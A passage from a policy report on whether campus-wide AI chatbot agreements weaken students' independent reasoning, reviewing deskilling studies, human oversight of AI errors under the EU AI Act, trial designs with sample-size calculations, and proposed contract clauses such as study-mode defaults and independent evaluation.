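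Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may therefore have got into the habit of looking less carefully, a habit that would fade some time after they stopped using AI. That would be a problem for a hospital if its AI system failed, but it would not be a lasting loss of skill.

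These studies tested qualified doctors, who did most of their training before AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

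### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) designed the experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with oversight of AI in mind. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging, which they consider important for supervising AI-written code. It did not test writing code.

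Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging, probably because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

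Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
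| Started with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as developers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The overall gap therefore came from half of the AI users. The AI users chose how to work, so some may have been less interested in learning Trio to begin with. People who kept asking the AI to find or rule out mistakes for them scored worst, which is a little worrying for anyone who plans to supervise AI that way.

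Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, objects in *How does AI impact skill formation?* to people treating the study as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The AI group was no slower, and "dumber" is too strong. The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last a month. The researchers paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which gave developers little reason to study. The quiz also tested knowledge of Trio, not whether the same people would catch a mistake in code an AI had written for them.

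Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because users of agents spend less time working out what to ask. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test agents, which most developers now use.

### Senior and junior patent lawyers

A study of patent lawyers is a closer match to oversight, because it had them correct someone else's draft without AI. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A randomly chosen group got an AI drafting assistant for daily work and training in how to use it. The registered plan, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), called for this group to be twice as large as the control group. Near the start and again three months later, the lawyers had to draft parts of a patent and correct two sample drafts.

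Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that lawyers with AI wrote drafts 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90. The attorneys who graded the drafts didn't know who had used AI. Junior lawyers (those with under seven years' experience) gained more than senior lawyers, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

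On day 90, everyone corrected drafts without AI. Seniors who had worked with AI for three months did 0.45 SD better than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, and their scores spread out in both directions. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (2026), Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence". A junior's drafts can improve a good deal without any improvement in the junior's own judgment.

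The result for juniors comes from only 24 people, seven of them in the control group. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 SD, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study. Google paid for the study and supplied the AI tool, and six of the seven authors work there. The seniors' gain may also be partly due to the training, which the control group didn't get.

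Even so, the seniors' result is evidence against the simple claim that using AI erodes unaided skill. It is consistent with the idea that people learn more from AI once they know enough to judge its output, though beginners can sometimes learn from it too. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a study in which law students who used AI first did better later without it, although revising with AI sometimes hurt the work of stronger writers. Contractor and Reyes cite similar evidence for customer-support agents in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*.

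### Whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

None of these workplace studies planted an error in an AI system's answer and counted who found it. An experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues came closer. Shen and Tamkin cite its finding that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks. But the experiment also included a business problem on which the researchers expected AI to mislead people, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer it correctly than those without.

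More than four in five of the consultants who worked without AI solved the problem, so most of those the AI misled probably had the skill to solve it themselves but didn't use it. A short training session on working with the AI did not prevent this. Unaided skill may be necessary for catching such an error, but it isn't enough.

Even experts can misjudge how much AI helps them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools date from early 2025 and the speeds will have changed, but the misjudgment matters for oversight because people who overrate an AI tool have less reason to check it.

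Subject knowledge may help people oversee AI. Fortune (2025) reports an impression from legal practice that senior lawyers often get the most from AI because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound and likely to persuade a particular judge. The patent study is consistent with this, but it tested lawyers on sample drafts, not on AI output with known errors.

Even less evidence supports AI literacy training. In the workshop study from the first section, students' ratings of their own AI skills were a poor guide to their performance. Shen and Tamkin note that researchers trying to reduce overreliance have mostly changed what people see when making a decision, for instance by adding explanations, and have paid less attention to what people know beforehand.

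Reminding students to check the AI's answers may not do much. Bainbridge describes plants that made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, and points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, if a university makes students tick a box saying they have checked the AI's answer, they may tick it without checking.

### Legal duties, and the staff who will have them

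The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires builders to design a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
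- interrupt or stop the system

Article 26 requires organisations to assign competent overseers and support them. Organisations must also monitor the AI system, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, stop using it and inform the builder.

The articles cover all the steps in the bus example, from understanding to overruling, but they set no test of competence and don't mention skill without AI. An organisation could perhaps satisfy them with a training course and a certificate.

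The postponed duties apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The listed education uses include admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, but a European university that turned one into a grading system could take on the builder's duties as well as its own.

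Lecturers and administrators would oversee the AI in these cases, and campus-wide agreements cover them too. An agreement may change their AI use more than students' use. In the California State survey, staff and faculty were far more likely than students to get AI tools through the institution.

Most current staff learned their jobs before chatbots, as Bainbridge's former manual operators learned theirs before automation. Newer teachers may not have that advantage, however. Dylan Kane, a mathematics teacher in Colorado, says in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) that AI tools help skilled teachers a bit but "risk de-skilling newer teachers". Kane had tried several chatbots but not Claude for Teachers, and offers no measurements. The worry still makes sense, because a teaching assistant who has never graded a hundred essays by hand has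 little to compare an AI system's proposed grade with.

### Whether human skill is still needed

AI now outperforms most experts at many tasks, so even a graduate with good unaided skill may be unable to judge its work. In patent drafting, for example, in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-written patents to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) evaluated more than a hundred drafts based on ten scientific reports, and an AI judge scored most of the AI configurations above a skilled human drafter.

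The general point is sound, even though Google and Meta both build AI and an AI judge may favour writing that resembles its own. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, asking a person to decide which of its decisions are acceptable is "an impossible task". For a growing share of routine work, a modest improvement in graduates' unaided skill will not change which AI mistakes they can catch.

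The reply is weaker where a correct answer depends on something the AI system hasn't been told. A lawyer who drafts worse than the system may still see that a patent leaves out the version of the invention that the client plans to sell. An editor can find mistakes in the work of a much better writer. Bainbridge thought people could at best judge whether such systems' decisions were acceptable, without retracing how they were made.

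Machines can also do much of the checking. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, gives more certainty than any human reader could. The user doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to know whether it proves the theorem that matters. Software tests work similarly. But no such program can certify that a study of bus fares uses a fair comparison city.

For questions of that kind, a second AI system can check the first, but it is less useful if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 reports contain a serious error. A checker that misses a fifth of them leaves 10 undetected, but if it shares many of the first system's errors and misses four-fifths, 40 remain. Someone has to find out which miss rate is closer to the real one, and *Vibe Patenting* used a professional patent attorney as an independent evaluator for a similar reason.

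Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do and concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. That conclusion is an interpretation of developers' accounts, not a measurement, and AI will surely get better at checking work. Among the Norwegian endoscopists, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, which shows that a tool can also make up for inexperience.

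A third possibility is that society needs only a limited number of skilled overseers, just as airline passengers don't need to know how to fly. This seems right for most graduates and most subjects, and it is a good reason not to require every student to be able to check everything. But the overseers still need training. Brookings argues that firms are hiring fewer junior workers because AI does the routine work that used to train them. If that continues, universities will have to provide more of the early practice, and they can't tell which first-year students will later oversee AI. Asking students to reason without AI in their main subject is a reasonable compromise.

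### The work left for people

Setting goals and judging evidence are harder to hand over to AI than routine work. The city's council has to decide whether more bus passengers are worth the lost fares, and checking cannot settle that. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe AI answering the questions about syntax and libraries that juniors used to take to senior colleagues. The questions juniors still take to them are about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software.

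It isn't clear that practice without AI prepares people for such decisions. Many of the juniors said they learned less deeply with AI, and one expected never to be as good as programmers who "grew up without artificial intelligence". That may be true, or every generation of programmers may feel this way about the one before. Seniors' good judgment may also come mostly from their years on the job rather than from what they practised at university.

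Nobody appears to have followed students from courses with different levels of AI use into work and then tested how many AI errors they miss. The Chinese exam records cover school pupils and include nothing after the exam. The developers took their quiz minutes after the task, and the lawyers were already qualified.

To see roughly how much the missing number matters, suppose each SD of unaided exam performance adds 0.4 SD to a person's ability to catch AI errors. A student who lost 0.2 SD in the exam would then be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 SD worse at catching errors. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile, a drop too small for an employer to notice in one graduate. If the loss were 1.4 SD, as in the Chinese monthly exams, the same student would fall to about the 29th percentile. The 0.4 is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero for work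 that a proof checker can verify and much higher for judging whether a study of bus fares used the right comparison.

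## How to measure whether an agreement weakens independent reasoning

A university can test how well its students reason without AI and whether its AI agreement has changed that, even though nobody can yet count the AI errors those students will miss at work. The figures most universities already have don't measure this. Sign-ins don't distinguish between students who use AI as a tutor and students who have it do their work, and they leave out the use of free chatbots.

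Student satisfaction can change independently of learning. In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose by about 0.3 SD while course-evaluation scores fell by about 0.1 SD, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues also ran their own survey, which only 41% of students answered. Among those who did, students who thought the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who thought it had made the course worse by 16 to 1. A university with only the course evaluations and this survey would have concluded either that nothing happened or that students loved the AI, and it could have concluded the same if exam scores had fallen.

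Another problem with grades is that instructors keep changing what goes into them. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that the weight of unsupervised work in final grades rose during the pandemic and has been falling since. An A in 2025 therefore reflects a different mix of work than an A in 2021.

### Exams without AI, at once and later

The best main measure is a supervised course exam that students take without AI. Li and colleagues accepted only exams with a verifiable way of keeping AI out, so a syllabus rule or an honour code did not count.

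The exam also has to be comparable from year to year. Departments can't reuse the whole exam, because old exams circulate, but they can keep a block of questions secret and repeat only those. Suppose the class average falls from 70 to 66, but students get 64% of the repeated questions right in both years. Then the new questions were probably harder, and the students are about as good as before.

A test straight after revision partly measures what students crammed the night before. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* avoided this with a surprise test a week later. A university could do something similar by asking students ten questions from the first statistics course in the first week of the second.

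### Finding planted errors

Exams measure only indirectly how well students can oversee AI. A more direct test is to give students a set of AI outputs, some with planted errors, and ask which ones they would accept.

*EduPanel* (2026) used this method with education experts, who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct rating, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) as when it was right (17%). A test for students should therefore record both whether they doubt an output and what they do with it.

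Students vary a great deal in how well they find mistakes in AI answers. *VArsity* (2025) describes a spring 2025 exercise in which instructors gave 30 power-engineering students a ChatGPT answer with three mistakes. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem alone first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know how to proceed.

Those were ChatGPT's own mistakes. Newer models make fewer of them on standard problems, so examiners will increasingly have to write errors themselves. They also need to include plenty of correct outputs. If 10 of 20 answers are wrong, a student who rejects all 20 catches every error but shows no judgment. A student who rejects seven of the wrong answers and one of the right ones has done much better.

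Asking students whether they check AI output is no substitute for testing whether they can judge its accuracy. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), students reported checking AI output often but reported less improvement in judging its accuracy. One student had accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law, and concluded that judging AI output depends on knowing the field.

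### Two existing critical-thinking tests

A university could also buy a test such as the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+). Students spend an hour writing a recommendation based on a file of reports, data and emails, then half an hour on 25 multiple-choice questions. The publisher puts scores from different versions and years on one scale, so a university can compare scores from before and after an agreement.

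The CLA+ has good overall reliability, meaning that it ranks people consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, Council for Aid to Education (2025), which publishes the test, reports a reliability of 0.85 for the total score, above the usual rule of thumb of 0.80. The multiple-choice subscores range from 0.49 to 0.64. The lowest is for "Critiquing an Argument", which has only five questions and tests the skill closest to checking an AI's reasoning. The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true loss of 0.20 SD would appear as 0.14 SD on that subscore. Detecting it would take about twice as many students as with a perfectly reliable test.

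A ten-question AI literacy test in *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) had a reliability of 0.63, which is acceptable for an average over more than 1.8 million vocational students but poor for judging any one student.

Effort is a bigger problem for the CLA+, because the score usually has no consequences for students. Zahner, Cortellini and colleagues analysed about 98,000 American test-takers. Among students near graduation, those who reported their best effort on the writing task scored 104 points (about 0.6 SD) higher than those who reported a moderate effort. After controlling for how engaging students found the task, each step on the five-step effort scale was associated with a difference of about a third of an SD. If half the students tried one step less hard after an agreement began, the average score could drop by about 0.17 SD even if no one's skills had declined.

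Some of the link between effort and scores may run the other way, since able students may enjoy the task more. But effort also responds to incentives. Association for Psychological Science's *Investigating the (Neglected) Role of Personality in Testing* describes a 2012 experiment by Liu, Bridgeman and Adler in which students who expected personal consequences were more motivated and scored higher. *A Strategy for Increasing Student Motivation on Low-Stakes Assessments* (Kornhauser, Minahan and colleagues, 2014) reports that appealing to students' sense of academic citizenship did not work. A university should probably make the test count for a few marks, and keep that number the same every year.

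The average student near graduation scored only 0.29 SD higher on the CLA+ than the average new student, so a loss of 0.2 SD would erase about two-thirds of that difference. The publisher's usual minimum sample is 100 students from each group, which gives a margin of error of about 0.28 SD, too wide to detect a 0.2 SD loss. The two groups also consist of different people, and the group near graduation excludes everyone who has dropped out.

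The main alternative, HEIghten, is a 45-minute online test from the Educational Testing Service. *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, a study in Ireland, found some of HEIghten's reliability figures "not optimal" but supported using the test where little depends on the score. HEQCO (2020), a government agency that studies higher education, reports that institutions in Ontario gave it to entering and graduating students in 2016–17, which gives those institutions the unusual advantage of a baseline from before ChatGPT.

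Either test would be a reasonable yearly check across a whole campus, but course exams are the better main measure because students already take them seriously and reasoning well depends heavily on the subject.

### Why withholding the chatbot fails

The obvious experiment would give seats to a random half of students and none to the rest. It fails because the rest have free chatbots. J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the arithmetic. The smallest effect a trial can detect grows in proportion to

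*1 / (c − s)*

where *c* is the share of the treated group that uses the thing under test and *s* is the share of the comparison group that uses it anyway. The number of students the trial needs grows with the square of this. If everyone with a seat uses AI, and so do 95% of those without one, the trial needs 1/0.05² = 400 times as many students as it would if nobody in the comparison group used AI.

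A trial that encourages some students to use a tool everyone can open has a milder form of the same problem. If encouragement raises use by 11 percentage points, as it did in Gallegos, the trial would have to be about 83 times as large as one in which encouragement changed every student's use to detect the same effect of using the tool.

A university can still randomise things that students can't easily get elsewhere, or wouldn't think of using:

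- an assistant built for one course, which withholds answers
- study mode as the default setting in the campus product
- advice on tutoring use, such as the emails Gallegos sent
- weekly practice sessions without AI

### A rollout that can answer the question

Before launch, the university gives the exam and the planted-error task, and saves the scores with students' earlier results. A university that has already launched can look for supervised exams from earlier years whose questions it kept. The University of California has a particularly good chance of finding them because its agreement began only in December 2026. Delay makes this harder. At a June 2025 workshop, the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial already expected that classes that had not adopted any AI would soon be difficult to find.

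Next, the university groups similar classes, such as introductory statistics sections, and draws lots within each group to decide which classes get the new tool first and which get it later. Drawing lots for whole classes is fairer than splitting a class, and it stops students from sharing the tool with classmates who don't have it. Instructors must choose their exam before they know the result of the draw, and the exam format, syllabus and teacher must stay the same throughout.

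This design's weak point is that its comparison group disappears. In Li and colleagues' trial, every waiting instructor brought in AI the next time they taught, so the comparison between classes lasted one term. Students from the waiting term can still serve as a comparison because they took the course without the tool. A university can test both groups without AI in the next course to see whether a gap has lasted, closed or widened. To measure losses that take years to develop, it should have some classes wait a year or more.

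### How many classes it takes

Suppose the university wants to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If it could randomise students one by one, each group would need

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 students*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD would quadruple the number.

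Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble each other, and the fortieth student in a class adds less information than the first. The within-class correlation measures this resemblance. With *m* students in a class and a correlation of *ρ*, J-PAL's formula multiplies the sample by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.10 = 4.9*

for classes of 40 and a correlation of 0.10. Each group then needs about 1,920 students, or 48 classes. Both groups together come to 3,840 students, less than 1% of California State's enrolment.

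Larger classes would barely reduce the number of classes the university needs, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between classes. With 80 students in each, it would still need about 44 classes per group.

Earlier scores help much more, because they account for differences that existed before the tool arrived. The number of classes per group is

*392 × [ρ × (1 − B) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − W) / m]*

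where *B* is the share of the differences between classes that earlier scores explain and *W* is the share they explain among students in the same class. If *B* is 60% and *W* is 40%, which are assumed values, the 48 classes fall to 21:

| Within-class correlation | Classes per group, no earlier scores | Classes per group, with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 48 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 86 | 36 |

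(With so few classes, the real requirement is a class or two higher.)

The intraclass correlation matters a lot, and published values come mostly from schools. *Protocol for a systematic review* cites an American recommendation of 0.20 for achievement tests and British estimates of 0.103 to 0.126 for primary mathematics. Mulolli and colleagues found that scores in grades 3 to 8 usually varied more between teachers in the same school than between schools, so a university shouldn't assume its classes are alike because they share a campus. It can calculate the correlation from its own past exams in an afternoon.

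A university should also recruit spare classes. Li and colleagues had to leave 23 of their 67 class-terms out of the learning analysis: ten because students could have used AI in the exams, six because the curriculum or assessment had changed, four because the instructor had changed, and three because of other problems. A university that expects to lose about a third of its classes should start with about 73 per group to finish with 48.

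Even the 19-university trial was small by this standard. Its class-level standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its estimate, was 0.12 SD, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 × 0.12 = 0.34 SD or larger. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, such a trial would detect it a little under 40% of the time. Any such trial that detected the effect would also overestimate it, because an estimate must reach about 0.24 SD to be statistically significant. The reported 0.26 SD may well be somewhat too high for this reason.

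None of these trials would measure the effect of the agreement as a whole, which includes any effect of students taking it as a sign that AI use is fine. A university system could try to measure this by launching the agreement on half its campuses a year early. With 11 campuses in each group and a correlation of just 0.02 between the scores of students on the same campus, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.18 SD, however many students it tested. The 0.02 SD drop in the average from the invented example earlier would be far too small to detect.

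### How the results can mislead

An instructor who gets the new tool may rewrite the exam to suit it. Scores then depend on both how much students learned and how hard the exam was. It helps to reuse the same questions and to have someone grade the papers without knowing which class they came from.

Students dropping out can bias the comparison between groups. If the weakest 10% of one group withdraw before the exam, the average of those who remain rises by about 0.2 SD, as large as the effect the university is looking for. The university should report how many students each group lost, and try to test those who left the course but not the university. Asking for consent can cause a similar bias. In the 19-university trial, an average of 79% of students in each class-term agreed to share their data, so the trial's class-level estimate, which is based on averages for everyone enrolled, is a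 useful check.

The university owns its exam scores, but it needs the vendor's usage records to explain them. San José State's evaluators waited months for such records from Udacity. Unless the contract says otherwise, the vendor can also change the product during a study. For example, OpenAI's plan to retire custom GPTs would have disrupted a trial of them in autumn 2026.

A one-term trial would have been too short to detect most of the loss on entrance exams in the Chinese county, which took about two years to appear in full. But longer follow-up can make results less precise. *Design Parameters for Planning the Sample Size of Individual-Level Randomized Controlled Trials* (Somers, Weiss and Hill, 2022) used data from 30 trials in American community colleges and found that the margin of error grows with time for most cumulative outcomes, such as credits earned. This may not be true of a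 single later exam, but the university should plan for a larger sample if it can.

### What a null result would mean

If the university runs the trial with 48 classes per group and estimates an effect of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to +0.14 SD. That would be good evidence that the tool did not lower the average student's score by 0.2 SD in those courses that term. A loss of 0.1 SD would still be possible, and so would a larger loss among weak students offset by gains among strong ones.

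Finding no difference between the two groups would not show that AI use in general is harmless, because both groups had chatbots all along. A loss of reasoning ability in both groups could be detected only by comparing results on the repeated exam questions with results from years before students had chatbots, and that comparison could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes since then.

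A null result would also be almost no evidence about the tool's effect on its users if only 15% of students open it, as at Maryland. Those students' scores would have to change by about 0.9 SD on average to move the average for all students by 0.14 SD.

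## Contract terms that could protect independent reasoning

The most detailed public model for AI contract terms comes from American schools. In September 2026, Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract of about 30 pages with ten binding principles. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, created the academy, which teaches educators how to use AI, in 2025 through a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The academy therefore has to enforce the standard against its own partners.

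These are the terms that matter most here:

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Data | Never train AI models on student or staff data, even with names removed, except to improve safety and security tools |
| Administrator control | Let the school turn products on or off by grade level, age and use |
| Action-taking features | Keep features that act for students outside the vendor's own systems off until an administrator turns them on |
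| Engagement | Offer no companion-style features designed to foster dependency or keep students engaged longer than the task requires |
| New features | Give notice of material changes and let administrators manage the settings |
| Exit | Let the school export its data free at any time, and for at least 30 days after the standard ends |
| Remedies | Accept that a school with these terms in its own contract can cancel over a serious breach the vendor fails to fix, and can seek damages |

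The data terms are strong, but they still let vendors use "telemetry", meaning usage data stripped of identities, to improve their products. Sparks points out that AI models can often identify people by cross-referencing such data.

The rule on action-taking features comes closest to protecting coursework. It would prevent an AI agent from submitting an assignment on the school's learning platform unless an administrator had allowed it, but a student could still have the chatbot write the assignment and then submit it herself. The engagement rule deals with chatbots that hold a student's attention for too long, so it doesn't address a student who delegates an essay, which may take her only two minutes.

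No clause requires evidence that students learn or a test of what they can do without AI. The closest is a promise to fund, within 12 months, a peer-reviewed study of how the products perform for different groups of students, which must cover equity and accessibility. The researchers control the questions, so they could also examine learning, but they are not required to.

### Whether the standard covers campus chatbots

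The standard applies to AI products "primarily designed and marketed for use by students, educators and administrators". It excludes general-purpose products for work, search and communication, even if schools license them. Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's product for school teachers, clearly meets this definition. Microsoft's Copilot, which UC Davis offers, probably does not when a university buys the ordinary workplace version.

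ChatGPT Edu is harder to classify. OpenAI markets it to universities, but the California State petitioners say it is a general-purpose product. If they are right, the standard would not cover it even if OpenAI signed.

The standard defines a customer as any educational entity in the United States, so universities could qualify. But the vendors have presented it as a standard for schools. Anthropic's own contract terms include the *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which covers only public school bodies.

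Anthropic's signing of the National Academy for AI Instruction standard became public on November 10, 2026. The text it signed has the same definitions and two-year term as Microsoft's. The standard also has an addendum for each vendor's special circumstances. Microsoft's addendum exempts two public-speaking tools from the limits on tracking and biometric data, and gives the company until the end of 2027 to obtain one of the required certifications.

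The signed text and the announcements differ on whether schools have to ask for these protections. Gioino (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they would apply to every district from November 1, even if the district did nothing. *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's protections also apply automatically to districts using Claude for Teachers. But the signed text promises the protections on request, to customers that opt in. A school that may need to enforce them should get them written into its own contract.

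OpenAI does not appear to have signed the standard, although the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said in September that the company had said it was willing to. California State, Colorado, Maine and the University of California all bought their systemwide agreements from OpenAI, so the standard does not protect their ChatGPT users.

### English standards and the University of California's faculty

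England has addressed learning more directly. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. An update in January 2026 added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. According to the law firm Stone King's summary, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, the cognitive development section responds to the risk of "cognitive offload". The education secretary went further, claiming in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that the standards prevent AI from "acting as a substitute for cognitive development".

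Guidance alone can't prevent that. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools did not yet meet the new expectations. In November 2026, ministers announced a government-run certification scheme and said they might require participation by law if too few companies joined (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The proposals cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*). English universities are not in the standards' stated audience, but they could ask vendors to meet the section on cognitive development.

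The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that faculty input should ultimately drive purchases of AI for academic use. It also recommends consulting instructors before buying a teaching tool, including instructors who will decline to use it, and considering the university's long-term reliance on commercial vendors. For research computing partnerships, it calls for open standards, joint decisions and exit clauses.

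The workgroup thought a systemwide deal with a major AI vendor for teaching was unlikely, because the campuses have so much autonomy. Less than a year later, the university announced one. The Academic Council had endorsed the report unanimously, but as a framework for discussion rather than binding policy, so the administration could go ahead without the council's agreement.

### Control by course

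The clauses proposed here are for a university that is buying or renewing a general-purpose chatbot, and its lawyers would need to adapt them. The contract should first close the gap in the teachers' standard:

> "Product" means every AI service that people access with a university login under this agreement, whether or not the vendor designed it for education.

It could then give instructors a say in how the product works in their courses:

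> The vendor will let each course's instructor choose whether the product is off, in study mode or fully available in that course's online space.

A chatbot setting that instructors control for each course would help with the mixed messages students now get. Students would see the rule for the course they are working on, and an instructor in an introductory course could stop the campus chatbot from doing the practice problems there. No study seems to have tested such a setting. The 19-university trial offers some indirect support because its instructors adapted AI to their own courses, but they did far more than choose a setting.

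Students could easily evade the control by leaving the course's space and pasting the problem into the ordinary chat window, where questions aren't linked to a course. Turning off a student's whole account would prevent this but is far too broad, because most students would lose the chatbot in courses that allow it. If 18% of faculty forbid AI, as at California State, and a student takes five courses whose instructors decide independently, the chance that at least one forbids it is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%.

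The main cost is technical. The university has to connect the chatbot to its learning platform, which also makes the vendor harder to replace.

### Study mode by default

> Student accounts will open in study mode. In this mode, the product explains ideas freely but asks for the student's attempt before helping to solve a problem, and it does not write work for students to hand in. It will give a complete answer no more than 5% of the time on 200 prompts from the university's assignments.

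The default is meant to reduce how often students unthinkingly hand their work to AI because it is quickest. The best evidence for it comes from the guarded chatbot in the Turkish experiment, but those pupils worked in supervised sessions and could not switch to another chatbot.

The clause leaves explanations unrestricted because restrictions can backfire, as they did in the trial by Fischer and colleagues.

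Without the numerical test, a vendor could call almost anything a study mode. The test would take a few staff days to run. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a product that narrowly fails deserves a second test before the university complains.

Even a good default would reach few students. At California State, roughly 21% of students use the university's version. If study mode led half of them to learn more, and each of those students gained 0.2 SD, the average for all students would rise by 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.021 SD. The gain is small, but the clause costs so little that it would probably still be worth having.

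Students should be able to leave study mode. Some will leave immediately, but locking them in would send many to free chatbots, where the university has no influence. The ordinary mode can remain the default for staff, who may have good reasons to want a finished draft.

The teachers' standard requires every feature a school has paid for to be equally available to all students. This could rule out different settings for different courses, or a trial in which some classes get a tool first, so a university that copies the standard should exempt both in its contract.

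### Notice before the product changes

> The vendor will give 60 days' notice before adding a feature that can complete or submit coursework, or changing how study mode responds. New features stay off until the university turns them on. Urgent security fixes are exempt.

Without such a clause, a university could carefully choose a chatbot in August and have a rather different product by October. Adding an agent that can take a whole online course, like the one in Yan's demonstration, would be a much bigger change than making the model faster. Such a change could also spoil a trial under way.

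Microsoft and Anthropic have both signed the teachers' standard, so similar terms are commercially realistic. The standard leaves the timing of most notices to the customer's agreement, although its implementation checklist refers to 30-day notices. A university needs more than 30 days to warn instructors, who may have already written a term's assignments. There is no direct evidence that notice improves learning.

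A vendor could get around the clause by changing the underlying model and calling it routine maintenance. The university can check for this by rerunning its 200 prompts each month. Under the clause, the campus product would also get new features later than the free one, which gives students another reason to use the free one.

### Independent evaluation with access to data

> The university will choose an independent evaluator. The vendor will provide usage records for each class, with identities replaced by codes, within 30 days of the end of each term. The evaluator will publish the results by an agreed date, and neither the vendor nor the university may delay or change them.

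This clause deals with the risk that a harmful agreement continues for years because nobody has checked. The 30-day deadline is meant to prevent a repeat of San José State's long wait for Udacity's records.

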